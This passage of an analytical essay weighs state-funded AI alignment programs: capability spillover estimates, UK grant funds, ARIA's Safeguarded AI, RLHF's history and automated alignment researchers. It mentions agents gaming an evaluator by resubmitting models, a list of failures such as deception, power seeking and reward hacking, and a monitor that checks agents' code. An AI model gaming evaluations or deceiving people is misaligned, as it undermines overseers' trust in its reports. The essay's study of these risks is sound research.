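| Use of the money | f | Frontier brought forward by |
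|---|---|---|
| $5 billion spread across all four companies' investment | 1.007 | 2 days |
| $5 billion added to one leader's $50 billion computing budget | 1.1 | 25 days |
| One $4 billion run, against a best private run of $2 billion, with methods half as efficient | 1 | no time |
| The same run with equally good methods | 2 | 6 months |

The first row uses a poor comparison, because much of the companies' capital spending pays for data centers that serve customers. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026), for example, reports that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled to about $31 billion in a single quarter. The strongest model comes from a single developer's run, not from the industry's total investment, so a program that put most of its budget into one run could matter far more than 0.7% suggests. But it would need the companies' best methods. If its methods were only half as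 efficient, it would have to spend twice as much as the best private run just to match it.

By this calculation, the small-budget defense also conflicts with Hammond's reason for building models. In his plan, f measures how early researchers see a new level of capability. A run that gives them a six-month preview also makes a model that strong exist six months sooner, so a program too small to speed up the frontier is also too small to give advance warning of more capable models. Hammond's several billion dollars might have bought a two-year preview in 2023 but might buy none by late 2026.

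Supporters can reply that a model in a sealed facility doesn't advance the frontier in the way that matters, because no customer, army or foreign government can use it. This distinction is fair, and it makes isolation the most important part of Hammond's plan. But under the plan, company researchers would do much of the red-tier work. They would learn which methods worked and could use them in later products, even if they took no files with them.

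### What a state adds besides money

Critics can also object that a government has resources money can't buy. Hamiltonian Journal lists the country's 17 national laboratories, federal supercomputers and vast scientific datasets in its argument that the Genesis Mission should grow into a national AGI partnership. A state also has classified data and the legal power to make companies cooperate.

Classified data would probably do the least to advance frontier AI capabilities. Satellite images or intercepted messages could make a model much better at intelligence work without making it much better at reasoning in general. Legal compulsion matters more, since it could put scarce chips and rival companies' secrets in one place.

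Pooling know-how could matter most. If three companies each have a different secret method that makes training 1.5 times as efficient, and the methods work together, a project that combines all three is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as efficient as any one company. Under the same growth assumption, this alone brings the frontier forward by seven months, at almost no cost. If the program also does the $4 billion run, f rises to 4.5 and the gain to 13 months. These figures are probably too high, because real methods overlap and some would fail in combination. Even so, a budget comparison can badly understate the effect of a program with Hammond's power to compel. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimate that a national AI project could accelerate the growth of training computation by two years. Their estimate assumes a race to AGI like the one the Commission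 recommended, so it doesn't apply to a $5 billion alignment program, but it gives an idea of what a determined government could do.

Supporters reasonably reply that the same powers can also slow frontier development. Hammond's red tier would let companies train the largest models only under official supervision, a restriction that no amount of research money could impose. Confidential disclosure might reassure each company that its rivals weren't about to overtake it. So a program with these powers could do more for safety, and also more damage, than an ordinary research institute or a program that had only money.

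The earlier comparison of safety and capabilities spending suggests that $5 billion would greatly enlarge alignment research. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies. Supporters who also want a frontier model therefore have to explain why training one is better than spending the same money on more researchers and experiments.

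### Drift in the founding design

These proposals include, from the start, some of what critics call drift. In the previous section's invented program, the sponsor's borrowing of a model for cyber defense counted as transfer. But under Hammond's plan, the fifth function is to let government agencies train and use advanced models on the program's own platform. A director of Rosenblatt's project who moved processors from alignment to capabilities could say that both were priorities. Aschenbrenner's Project would be a capabilities program from its first day, and alignment research would be the work most at risk of being displaced.

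Alignment can be redefined just as early. On its website, AE Studio promises officials that a nation with aligned AI gets "AI it can trust with the mission". A defense agency that signed up on those terms would have little need to redefine alignment later.

An auditor who looked only for departures from the charter might therefore find nothing wrong with a program that used most of its computing power on stronger models. Critics of these proposals would do better to object to the design than to predict that the program will depart from it. They could ask what share of the computing power would go to alignment research in the first year, and who could cancel a training run after a bad test result. Hammond says where the largest runs may take place, but he doesn't say which results would stop the next one.

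## The case for a state program that trains no frontier models

A state can run an alignment program that owns no powerful models by giving grants to universities and nonprofits and arranging for their researchers to use models trained by others. Britain has gone furthest with this approach.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) opened the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million. By 20 February 2026, when ministers announced the first grants, its funding had passed £27 million, for 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of this. The other funders include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences, and British, Canadian and Australian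 public bodies.

About one applicant in 13 got a grant. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. The institute shortlisted 101 applications. Each shortlisted applicant spent a few weeks improving the proposal with a research sponsor from the institute, and a panel that excluded those sponsors then judged the revised proposals.

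Grants run from £50,000 to £1 million, and average £450,000 if the 60 projects share the whole £27 million. Researchers may also get cloud computing and API credits, which pay for queries to a company's model without giving them a copy of it. Companies can apply too, but some of them receive venture capital in exchange for shares. The advisory board includes the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser, and Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research.

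In UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, the institute asks for work on two problems: how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. The successful projects draw on mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, among other fields. For example, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying whether designers can shape an AI system's behavior by choosing what it remembers and forgets. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, is developing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in ordinary language that people can follow. (Bengio's place on the board makes this grant an awkward one, though the institute says its reviews take conflicts of interest into account.)

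The government promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but none appears to have opened. By August, a notice on UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said, without giving a reason, that a similar program was unlikely in 2026, though the institute still expected to offer other academic grants. Members of the team that ran the fund had by then announced a private institute called Resolution. Their departure may be one reason, but that is only a guess.

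### What a sponsor could still redirect

The money is spread over 60 outside teams, so no director has a central pool of staff and processors to move from alignment to capabilities. A sponsor who wanted a frontier training run would have to start a different program. The payment terms also help. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) states that the institute normally pays monthly in arrears, once a team has reported on its milestones. The institute won't pay for equipment meant mainly for use after the project ends, so a team can't slowly assemble a data center out of grants.

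The fund also has little to transfer, since it has no model weights. Teams own what they invent, but the Alignment Project gets a worldwide license to use it and may sublicense it. In principle, the government could use a sublicense to pass a method to a defense ministry or a company, though open publication would give them much the same thing.

Supporters of such programs often stress theory, because a theorem about when a training method produces safe behavior gives an army nothing to deploy. The Alignment Project is only partly theoretical. UK AISI told applicants it had no preference between theoretical and empirical work, and its priorities include many experiments on models.

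A sponsor could redefine the research priorities fairly easily, because it could rewrite them before each grant round without breaking any contracts. The current priorities already refer to "risks to our collective security", which a defense official could read broadly. But existing grants would continue under their old terms, and researchers who disliked the new priorities could choose not to apply.

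Of the ways an alignment program could turn into a capabilities program, capability spillover is the one that grants do least to prevent. One of the 60 projects, led by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, is about optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. With ordinary optimizers, developers can't easily predict which of many possible solutions a model will reach. Silverstein and Ganguli's method follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training away from misaligned solutions. But the team will also test whether a related change to the model's design can speed up training and improve performance.

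Suppose that the change worked at the largest scale and let developers reach the same loss with 10% less computation. The effective size of the largest run would rise by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.9, or 1.11. If that size otherwise grows fourfold a year, as in the earlier calculations, the frontier would arrive

log 1.11 ÷ log 4 = 0.076 years

sooner, or about 28 days. Adding $5 billion to one leading developer's $50 billion computing budget brought it forward by only 25. The 10% is invented, many promising training methods fail at large scale, and somebody else might have found this one anyway. But a program's budget is clearly a poor guide to its spillover, because ideas that save computation are worth far more than they cost to find.

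### Safeguarded AI drops its machine-learning team

The other British program planned to develop some capabilities itself. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, set aside £59 million for a program that ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes as a search for quantitative safety guarantees, which few researchers had worked on. One strand would build tools for stating and proving mathematical facts about how a system behaves. Another, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), would fund a single effort by a dedicated team to develop the machine-learning capabilities needed to use those tools.

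ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand in late 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), program director David Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought companies would soon produce many of the abilities he needed "by default", which made a separate team much less valuable. In the terms used earlier, he expected both the team's ΔC and its benefit to safety to be small.

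This is a modest counterexample to the idea that a state program will always pursue more capability when it can. It is only modest because Dalrymple wanted strong models and gave up building them only once others were building them. The change was also quick. Dalrymple mentioned his doubts to a colleague and to ARIA's chief technology officer, who suggested stopping at once, and the chief executive agreed on a call. That speed should worry anyone who relies on a program's founding plan, because an agency that can drop a strand of research after a few conversations could presumably add one as quickly.

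In the remaining work, Dalrymple's team wants to extend its proof tools from systems that control physical equipment to software, computer hardware and groups of AI agents. His leading idea for a demonstration was a firewall that is mathematically proven to work, for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. ARIA has since made cybersecurity the main application, and Dalrymple has moved to an advisory role. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis V2* describes tools for "fleets of AI agents" that write verified software quickly and in bulk.

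Whether this counts as mission drift is debatable. Dalrymple says the vision hasn't changed, and proofs can help people check AI systems' work. But a better firewall protects a power station from hackers without making any AI system pursue what its developers intended. So the program has moved some way from alignment towards security.

ARIA will also release the tools as open source, and Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will train models on them to improve the models' formal reasoning. He calls this spillover a win-win. A model that must supply a proof for every possible case can't pass by deleting a test it fails, and models that are better at proofs make the tools more useful. The argument is good if the improvement stays within verified software, but if it carries over to mathematics and programming in general, ARIA will have helped companies build more capable models.

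### Access to models that already exist

In the United States, the National Science Foundation has taken another approach by funding the National Deep Inference Fabric, a research service based at Northeastern University, with a $9 million grant announced in 2024. The service runs large open-weight models on shared hardware. Researchers submit experiments that read or change the numbers inside a model as it produces an answer, and the service runs them and returns the results. The grant pays for running models rather than training them, and a university team can study a model far too large for its own computers. But the service can host only models whose developers have released the weights, which excludes most of the strongest ones.

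A government could study closed models if it had a secure place to keep them. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger version of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had a budget of about $10 million a year in mid-2025. The new center would do alignment research as well as testing, for $67–155 million a year plus $155–275 million to set it up. It would keep companies' model weights on a cluster with no outside connection, secure enough to withstand attacks by foreign intelligence services. The memo suggests that such a cluster might need only 128 to 512 advanced processors.

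The small size is itself a safeguard. Meta used 16,000 processors to train Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from 2024. A run that took two months on 16,000 processors would take more than five years on 512 of the same kind, and the result would be out of date by then. An auditor can also count processors more easily than judge whether an experiment is about alignment. But holding the weights of frontier models makes transfer possible again, because a sponsor could use such a model without having to train it. The proposed center's director would also advise the president and the National Security Council on AI threats, which would put the center much closer to a security sponsor than a fund for mathematicians would be.

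### Publishing alignment and keeping capabilities private

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a LessWrong post, suggests that state programs of any design publish their alignment methods in full, including code, training procedures and tests, and keep private whatever makes models more capable. The reason, as in the earlier objection to secrecy, is that Americans would be safer if rival states had these methods too. The post concedes that agencies won't publish voluntarily, so it proposes that legislators compel them and that an independent authority decide what counts as alignment.

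The argument is strong where a method only affects safety. Suppose that n developers each have an independent chance p of losing control of a dangerous system. The chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With two developers and p at 10%, this is 19%. The table shows what happens if a new method halves p for each developer that uses it. The figures are invented.

| Who uses the method | Developers | Chance that at least one loses control |
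|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | 19.0% |
| One developer, in secret | 2 | 14.5% |
| Both, after publication | 2 | 9.8% |
| Everyone, and publication helps a third catch up | 3 | 14.3% |
| Everyone, and publication helps two more catch up | 4 | 18.5% |

Publication does twice as much good as secrecy when it adds no new developers. One new developer removes nearly all of that advantage, and a second makes publication worse than secrecy. This comparison may understate the value of publication, because the new developers might have caught up later on their own, without the safer method.

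The argument therefore depends on how often alignment methods also help capabilities. The post is inconsistent on this. It says that publishing has no strategic downside, but also admits that reinforcement learning from human feedback improves both alignment and capability. For mixed methods, it proposes removing the details that would help capabilities, and accepting a small strategic downside where that is impossible. This is sensible, but it contradicts the claim that publishing has none. The post's main claim also fits poorly with AE Studio's case for a negative alignment tax, since rivals would want to read about a method that makes products better.

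In practice, decisions about publication depend on the case. UK AISI told applicants that any restrictions would depend on the project and who funded it, and that venture capital would likely bring more of them. Resolution intends to publish quickly by default, after checking whether each result is dual-use, meaning it could serve harmful purposes as well as good ones.

### The sums are small

One complaint is that none of this amounts to a crash program. £27 million is about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its grant. A program with $5 billion a year would spend that in less than three days.

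But it isn't clear that grants could absorb much more money quickly. If UK AISI had funded all 800 applications at the average rate, including those its reviewers thought weak, it would have spent about £360 million ($480 million), or about a tenth of the $5 billion. Larger and longer grants would attract more applicants, so the real limit is higher, but Resolution also lists a shortage of experienced researchers among the constraints on funding.

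A sponsor with $5 billion to spend in a year would have to find something else to buy, most obviously processors. The hypothetical program described earlier began to move in this direction. Spending on the scale of a crash program therefore pushes a program towards owning the means to train models. A state could fund a field ten times the size of the Alignment Project and still avoid most of that pressure. People who think superintelligence is two years away may reasonably find this too slow.

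### Companies hold the models and some of the money

The companies that build frontier models also decide who may study them. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that laboratories like itself are uniquely placed to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power. It thinks outsiders are better placed to explore theory and unorthodox ideas. That may be true, but this division of labor is also convenient for OpenAI, because it leaves nobody outside the companies examining their newest models closely.

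Supporters of grants can answer that much useful research doesn't need frontier models, and that UK AISI's own staff get priority access to them. But the 60 outside teams don't automatically get the same access. API credits let them see a model's answers but not how it produces them.

Critics also worry that company funding will influence the research. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million. It says that its grant has no influence on how the fund chooses projects and only pays for more of those that reviewers had already approved. This is plausible, since the selection was well under way. However, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows more influence than OpenAI claims to have, because each funder may score applications by its own criteria before the final decisions.

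Companies could also influence UK AISI indirectly, if the institute avoided projects that might embarrass a company whose money it wanted again. The institute could largely settle the question of influence by publishing which funder paid for which project, and which approved projects no funder picked. Company money also has an advantage. OpenAI says it wants to support research that would still matter if today's dominant methods do not scale, and a company busy with its next product may well neglect such work.

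### Does this work need a state?

The strongest challenge to public funding comes from Resolution, founded partly by people who used to administer that funding. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, other members of AISI's alignment team, and researchers from the nonprofit Timaeus. They hope to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

Much of Resolution's work will be theoretical. One aim is to prove that certain training methods make the chance of unsafe behavior tolerably low, given enough training time and data. Such proofs exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, so Resolution will have to make assumptions about how training behaves and test them experimentally. It also plans to automate much of the research with existing frontier models. Even theorists may therefore depend on the companies that make these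 models, although for this they need a model's answers rather than its weights.

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* shows how quickly a private funder can act. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation, while the Alignment Project took almost seven months from its launch to announce its first awards. Resolution will get $108 million, plus $52 million if its hiring and its need for computing justify it. The $108 million alone is three times the Alignment Project's fund. The grant is the funder's largest for technical AI safety so far, according to its chief executive in Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). Resolution says it will use its processors for small and medium experiments, with no large training runs.

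So this kind of research doesn't need state funding at its present scale. Some of UK AISI's staff were already doing similar work at public expense, so the new institute may add less alignment research than it funds. It may have been useful mainly as a place where these researchers could gather and learn which projects deserved money.

Private funding also makes research dependent on its funders. Resolution has a single funder for now, which could change its mind just as a government could. For larger sums, it looks to the OpenAI Foundation and to people who will become rich when Anthropic goes public. Money from those sources would tie independent alignment research to the success of the companies it is supposed to check. Resolution stayed out of those companies partly because it "might need to yell" if it finds only evidence that alignment is hard, which would be easier if its donors didn't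 own AI shares. Public money would help, provided the government wasn't racing to build the same systems.

A state can also give alignment researchers access to unreleased models, which a donor's money cannot buy. Resolution expects companies to keep some of their best models from the public for long periods and to share them only with organizations that have very good security. It adds that a company may be unable to share a model if others have a say in who gets access. If a government has such a say, independent alignment researchers will need its permission whether or not they take its money.

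## Does alignment research need frontier models, and does it speed them up?

Some alignment researchers need an unreleased model, while others need only pen and paper. Whether their work requires a frontier model doesn't determine whether it helps developers build stronger ones. Testers could study a frontier model for years without making it more capable, while the Stanford team working on optimizers could speed up frontier training without ever using a frontier model. A program that trains no models may therefore still speed up the development of stronger ones.

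### The argument for working at the frontier

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is a well-known defense of doing safety research on the most capable models. The company thought AI's impact might be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution and could begin within a decade. It gave three main reasons for building large models. Some dangerous behavior may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some alignment methods rely on the model's own help, for example to criticize its answers, and weak models do this poorly. Researchers also have to test methods on large models to learn whether they keep working as models grow.

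There is some evidence that alignment research needs large models. Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) looks back on his alignment work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. In the discussion of the post, he says he had expected methods such as debate, in which models argue for opposing answers before a human judge, to give interesting results on Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. He underestimated the model size needed by a factor of about 100, so a team that had only Curie might have given up on a method that just needed a larger model.

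The need for frontier models can be temporary, though. Developers now give away models far larger than Curie, so a program that can wait a few years depends much less on frontier models.

Critics of Anthropic's argument mostly doubt that a company can act on it safely. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, objects that the company doesn't discuss the incentives of its founders, funders and employees, who will all face strong pressure to accelerate. *What could be more topical on the EAF* claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models, but that it later released models that advanced the frontier. If that account is right, it is a warning about organizations that own frontier models, including public ones, but it doesn't show that the research could have been done without such models.

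### What different kinds of research need

Alignment research falls roughly into five groups according to the models it requires.

| Research | What it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | No model, or a little computing to check assumptions | Proving when a training method gives safe behavior |
| Known failures | Small models that anyone can download | Training a model to stop flattering its users |
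| Behavior of strong models | The right to send queries to a frontier model | Testing whether it lies under pressure |
| Internal workings of strong models | The weights, or copies saved during training | Finding out how a model represents a lie |
| Origins of a strong model's goals | Control over a large training run | Changing the training data to see whether a bad goal still forms |

Only the work in the last row requires a new large model. For some of that work, researchers could instead train smaller models of several sizes and check whether a result holds as size increases. This would be weaker evidence than a frontier run, because a failure that appears only in the largest models would not show up.

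Most of the other work needs permission from a model's owner, which a government can require or buy. Grants already pay for much of the theory. The table therefore supports a modest claim, that important parts of alignment research require access to a frontier model and a small part may require training one. A director who wants to own a frontier model should be able to name an experiment that the program could not run on someone else's.

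### When the model is the researcher

Automated alignment research also depends on capable models, because AI systems do the research themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known failures, one at a time, in models with two to seven billion parameters.

| Failure | What the model does |
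|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it reads |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps for needless advantage |
| Deception | Says what it privately knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group drive its answer |
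| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Four AI agents first surveyed the literature on a failure. Five others then worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent chose a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate evaluator scored the trained model, and the agents shared their results. They were not allowed to train on test questions or copy the behavior of a stronger model, and a monitor read their code to enforce these rules.

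The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that rises from 40% to 70% has closed half of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each of three to five tests. This mean is zero if any one test shows no improvement. The evaluator also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

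For all ten failures, the top method improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. This is encouraging for research on small models, although even the larger models were far below the frontier.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and had up to eight hours for each idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't help.

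Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and each winning automated method was the best of roughly 150, so luck inflated its score. The agents' clearest advantage is cost. Each agent costs about $4 an hour in model queries, so running five for 48 hours cost $960, not including processors. Eight hours of a human researcher's time cost $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

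In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on a version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best version Sonnet produced scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Outside researchers could run this experiment only if a developer gave them an unfinished frontier model.

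All ten failures already had tests, and the results may not extend to research whose quality people can't easily judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI agents could produce convincing research with systematic errors that neither humans nor other agents notice, even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. Developers would then trust a model they had failed to align. Chen and colleagues found outright cheating in only 39 of 1,601 attempts in their experiment, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same model to try for a luckier score, but they add that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

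### Why automation ties alignment to capability

A program that relies on automated researchers gets more done when its models improve, so it has a reason to want the strongest model available and to welcome progress that it might otherwise fear. But it can query a company's model, so it still doesn't need to own one.

The skills also carry over almost entirely. An agent that reads papers, proposes training methods and improves an alignment score can work on a capability score too. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) notes that frontier models already help build their successors, and asks whether they can speed up alignment research as well. Two projects that predate Chen and colleagues' study suggest that they can help with some of it. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks. In work announced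 in April 2026, Anthropic found that its agents beat human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision.

But capability research may benefit more from automation. Chen and colleagues expect feedback on capability to be easier to get than feedback on alignment, while some alignment failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. If automation speeds up development more than alignment research, then by the earlier rule of thumb the world will be less prepared for each new level of capability. A program could try to prevent this by building better alignment tests, since automated researchers need a measure of success to work toward.

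### How human feedback reached ChatGPT

The best-known case of possible capability spillover is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or a video game and picked the one they preferred. A second network, called a reward model, learned to predict their choices. It gives each clip a reward r, and

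chance that a person prefers A to B = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If the reward model scores A one point higher than B, it predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer A. The researchers then trained the system to earn high rewards from this model. Alignment researchers wanted the method because it could teach a system goals that people recognize but can't easily write down.

Christiano saw reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a first step and wanted to build more ambitious methods, such as debate, on top of it. His first attempt with language models, in mid-2017, looked unpromising. Geoffrey Irving, later UK AISI's chief scientist, started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. The team also had to build a lot of infrastructure for training these models.

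In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper reported that human raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The raters were judging how well the models followed instructions, and the small model hadn't acquired the larger one's knowledge. RLHF had mostly made existing abilities easier to use, so it would be a mistake to read the result as a 135-fold gain in capability. With the same amount of training data for both models, the earlier formula would turn such a gain into log 135 ÷ log 4, or about three and a half years of progress.

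ChatGPT followed in November 2022. By January it had about 100 million monthly users, according to an estimate by the bank UBS quoted in a comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. If RLHF caused much of that success, alignment researchers helped set off a commercial race.

### Christiano's defense and the replies

Christiano argues that RLHF wasn't very important to profits at the time. He writes that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF once it mattered commercially. Safety researchers are also a small share of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, so he expects them to accelerate it only slightly by accident. He guesses that his own work from 2017 to 2020, including early language model training, brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He weighs this against the value of solving basic problems first,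 so that researchers can study the harder ones in real systems.

In the discussion, Christiano's main critic argued that ChatGPT's effect was like an extra $10 billion of investment in AI, and credited RLHF with at least half of it. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was a free, convenient conversational assistant, released when most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought that not releasing it would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, while the critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

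They also disagreed about how well models would have worked without RLHF. OpenAI had fine-tuned one version of GPT-3.5 on highly rated answers and trained the next with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano considered the difference between the two versions real but modest, although commenters noted that the second might also have had better data. The critic pointed to Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which had apparently been trained without RLHF and behaved so badly that it seemed commercially unviable. But the claim about its training was a guess, and another commenter thought Microsoft had done the training poorly.

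Another objection to this defense is that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, alignment researchers added neither harm nor benefit by developing it. Christiano answered that doing things sooner and differently matters. This is fair, but the same point applies to the harm. His best reason for developing RLHF early was to start on the next methods, yet he concedes in the discussion that most of the follow-up work didn't go well on GPT-3 and seems to have started working only later. Some of the benefit of starting early therefore never came, which weakens his case.

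I would give the estimates in weeks little weight, since both sides guessed at how investment turns into progress. But the disagreement suggests that spillover can happen mainly through demand, when a popular product attracts money. Such spillover would take years to appear and would not show up in an alignment program's own accounts.

Christiano also concedes that the strongest argument that the work did harm is about safety-minded people helping to train language models at all, rather than about RLHF itself. This matters more for a crash program, because engineers who build large training systems for alignment experiments acquire tools and skills that are useful for any large model. A program that only ran experiments on models trained by others would produce fewer of these tools and skills.

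### From checking steps to reasoning models

Process supervision looks at first like an even clearer case of spillover. Developers reward a model for each correct step, instead of for a correct final answer as in outcome supervision. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a 2023 OpenAI paper on mathematics problems, used human judgments of individual steps to train a reward model, which then picked the best of many proposed solutions.

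Suppose such a reward model assigns the four steps of a solution a 95%, 90%, 40% and 95% chance of being correct. Multiplying them gives the whole solution a score of 32%, and the third step stands out as the likely mistake. A check on the final answer alone could miss that mistake if a second error canceled it out.

Process feedback helps alignment because it rewards a model for reasoning that people approve of, so the model gains less from reaching the right answer by a strange route. It also improves the model's mathematics. Ren, Basart and colleagues complain in *Safetywashing* (2024) that researchers increasingly used "scalable oversight", which originally meant supervising systems more capable than people, to refer to process feedback and better mathematics scores.

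The next step in the story would be reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI released the first widely known one, o1, in September 2024. It said that reinforcement learning had taught the model to use its chain of thought productively, but didn't say whether the training had rewarded individual steps. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its methods for R1 in more detail in 2025. It mainly rewarded correct final answers, and it listed process reward models, which score individual steps, among its unsuccessful attempts.

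The public record indicates that work on process supervision and work on reasoning models shared an interest in step-by-step reasoning, and probably some tools and staff. But the companies haven't disclosed enough to show that this alignment research produced the jump in capabilities, and R1 is decent evidence that developers could build a reasoning model without process supervision.

Capability gains can also help alignment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that reasoning models perform better because of their chain of thought, which also makes them easier to oversee. It recommends improving the performance of safe designs so that developers lose less by choosing them. Following this advice means producing some capability gains on purpose. This resembles the negative alignment tax that AE Studio advertises to officials, though the aim here is to make a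 particular safe design competitive.

### Do safety tests measure capability?

Both histories concern single methods. *Safetywashing* looked more broadly at whether models score better on safety tests simply because they are more capable. Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of these scores that best separated the models. This combination explained about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.

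They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings match exactly, zero means they have no consistent relationship, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. On every safety test, a higher score meant a safer model.

| Safety test | What it covers | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in oversight experiments | 88.8% |
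| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing disguised harmful requests | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behavior in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
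| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. About half of the safety tests were strongly correlated with capability. The negative figures mean that the more capable models in this group were more sycophantic and knew more about dangerous biology, so capability alone did not make them safer overall.

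Small choices in measurement can decide the result. A calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, combines calibration error with a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. Suppose that one model is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% sure, while another is right 95% of the time and always says 90%. For a yes-or-no question, their scores (lower is better) are

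(0.60 − 0.60)² + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24

(0.95 − 0.90)² + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.05

The second model scores much better although it is worse calibrated. In Ren and colleagues' data on language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

These correlations are poor evidence of spillover because they don't show that work on a safety test makes models more capable. They show how safety scores change as models become more capable, which is better evidence about drift by redefinition. If a sponsor judged an alignment program by TruthfulQA or MT-Bench, the director could meet the target by training a larger model, and every annual review would record that as alignment progress.

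One defense is to hold the model fixed and measure only what a method adds to it, as Chen and colleagues did in August 2026. Ren and colleagues doubt that such conventions will last, because researchers have dropped them before, and prefer tests that exclude capability by design. Chen and colleagues' capability check also rejects only methods that make a model less capable, not those that make it more capable. To limit spillover, a program could add a check for methods that make a model more capable and review large gains before publication.

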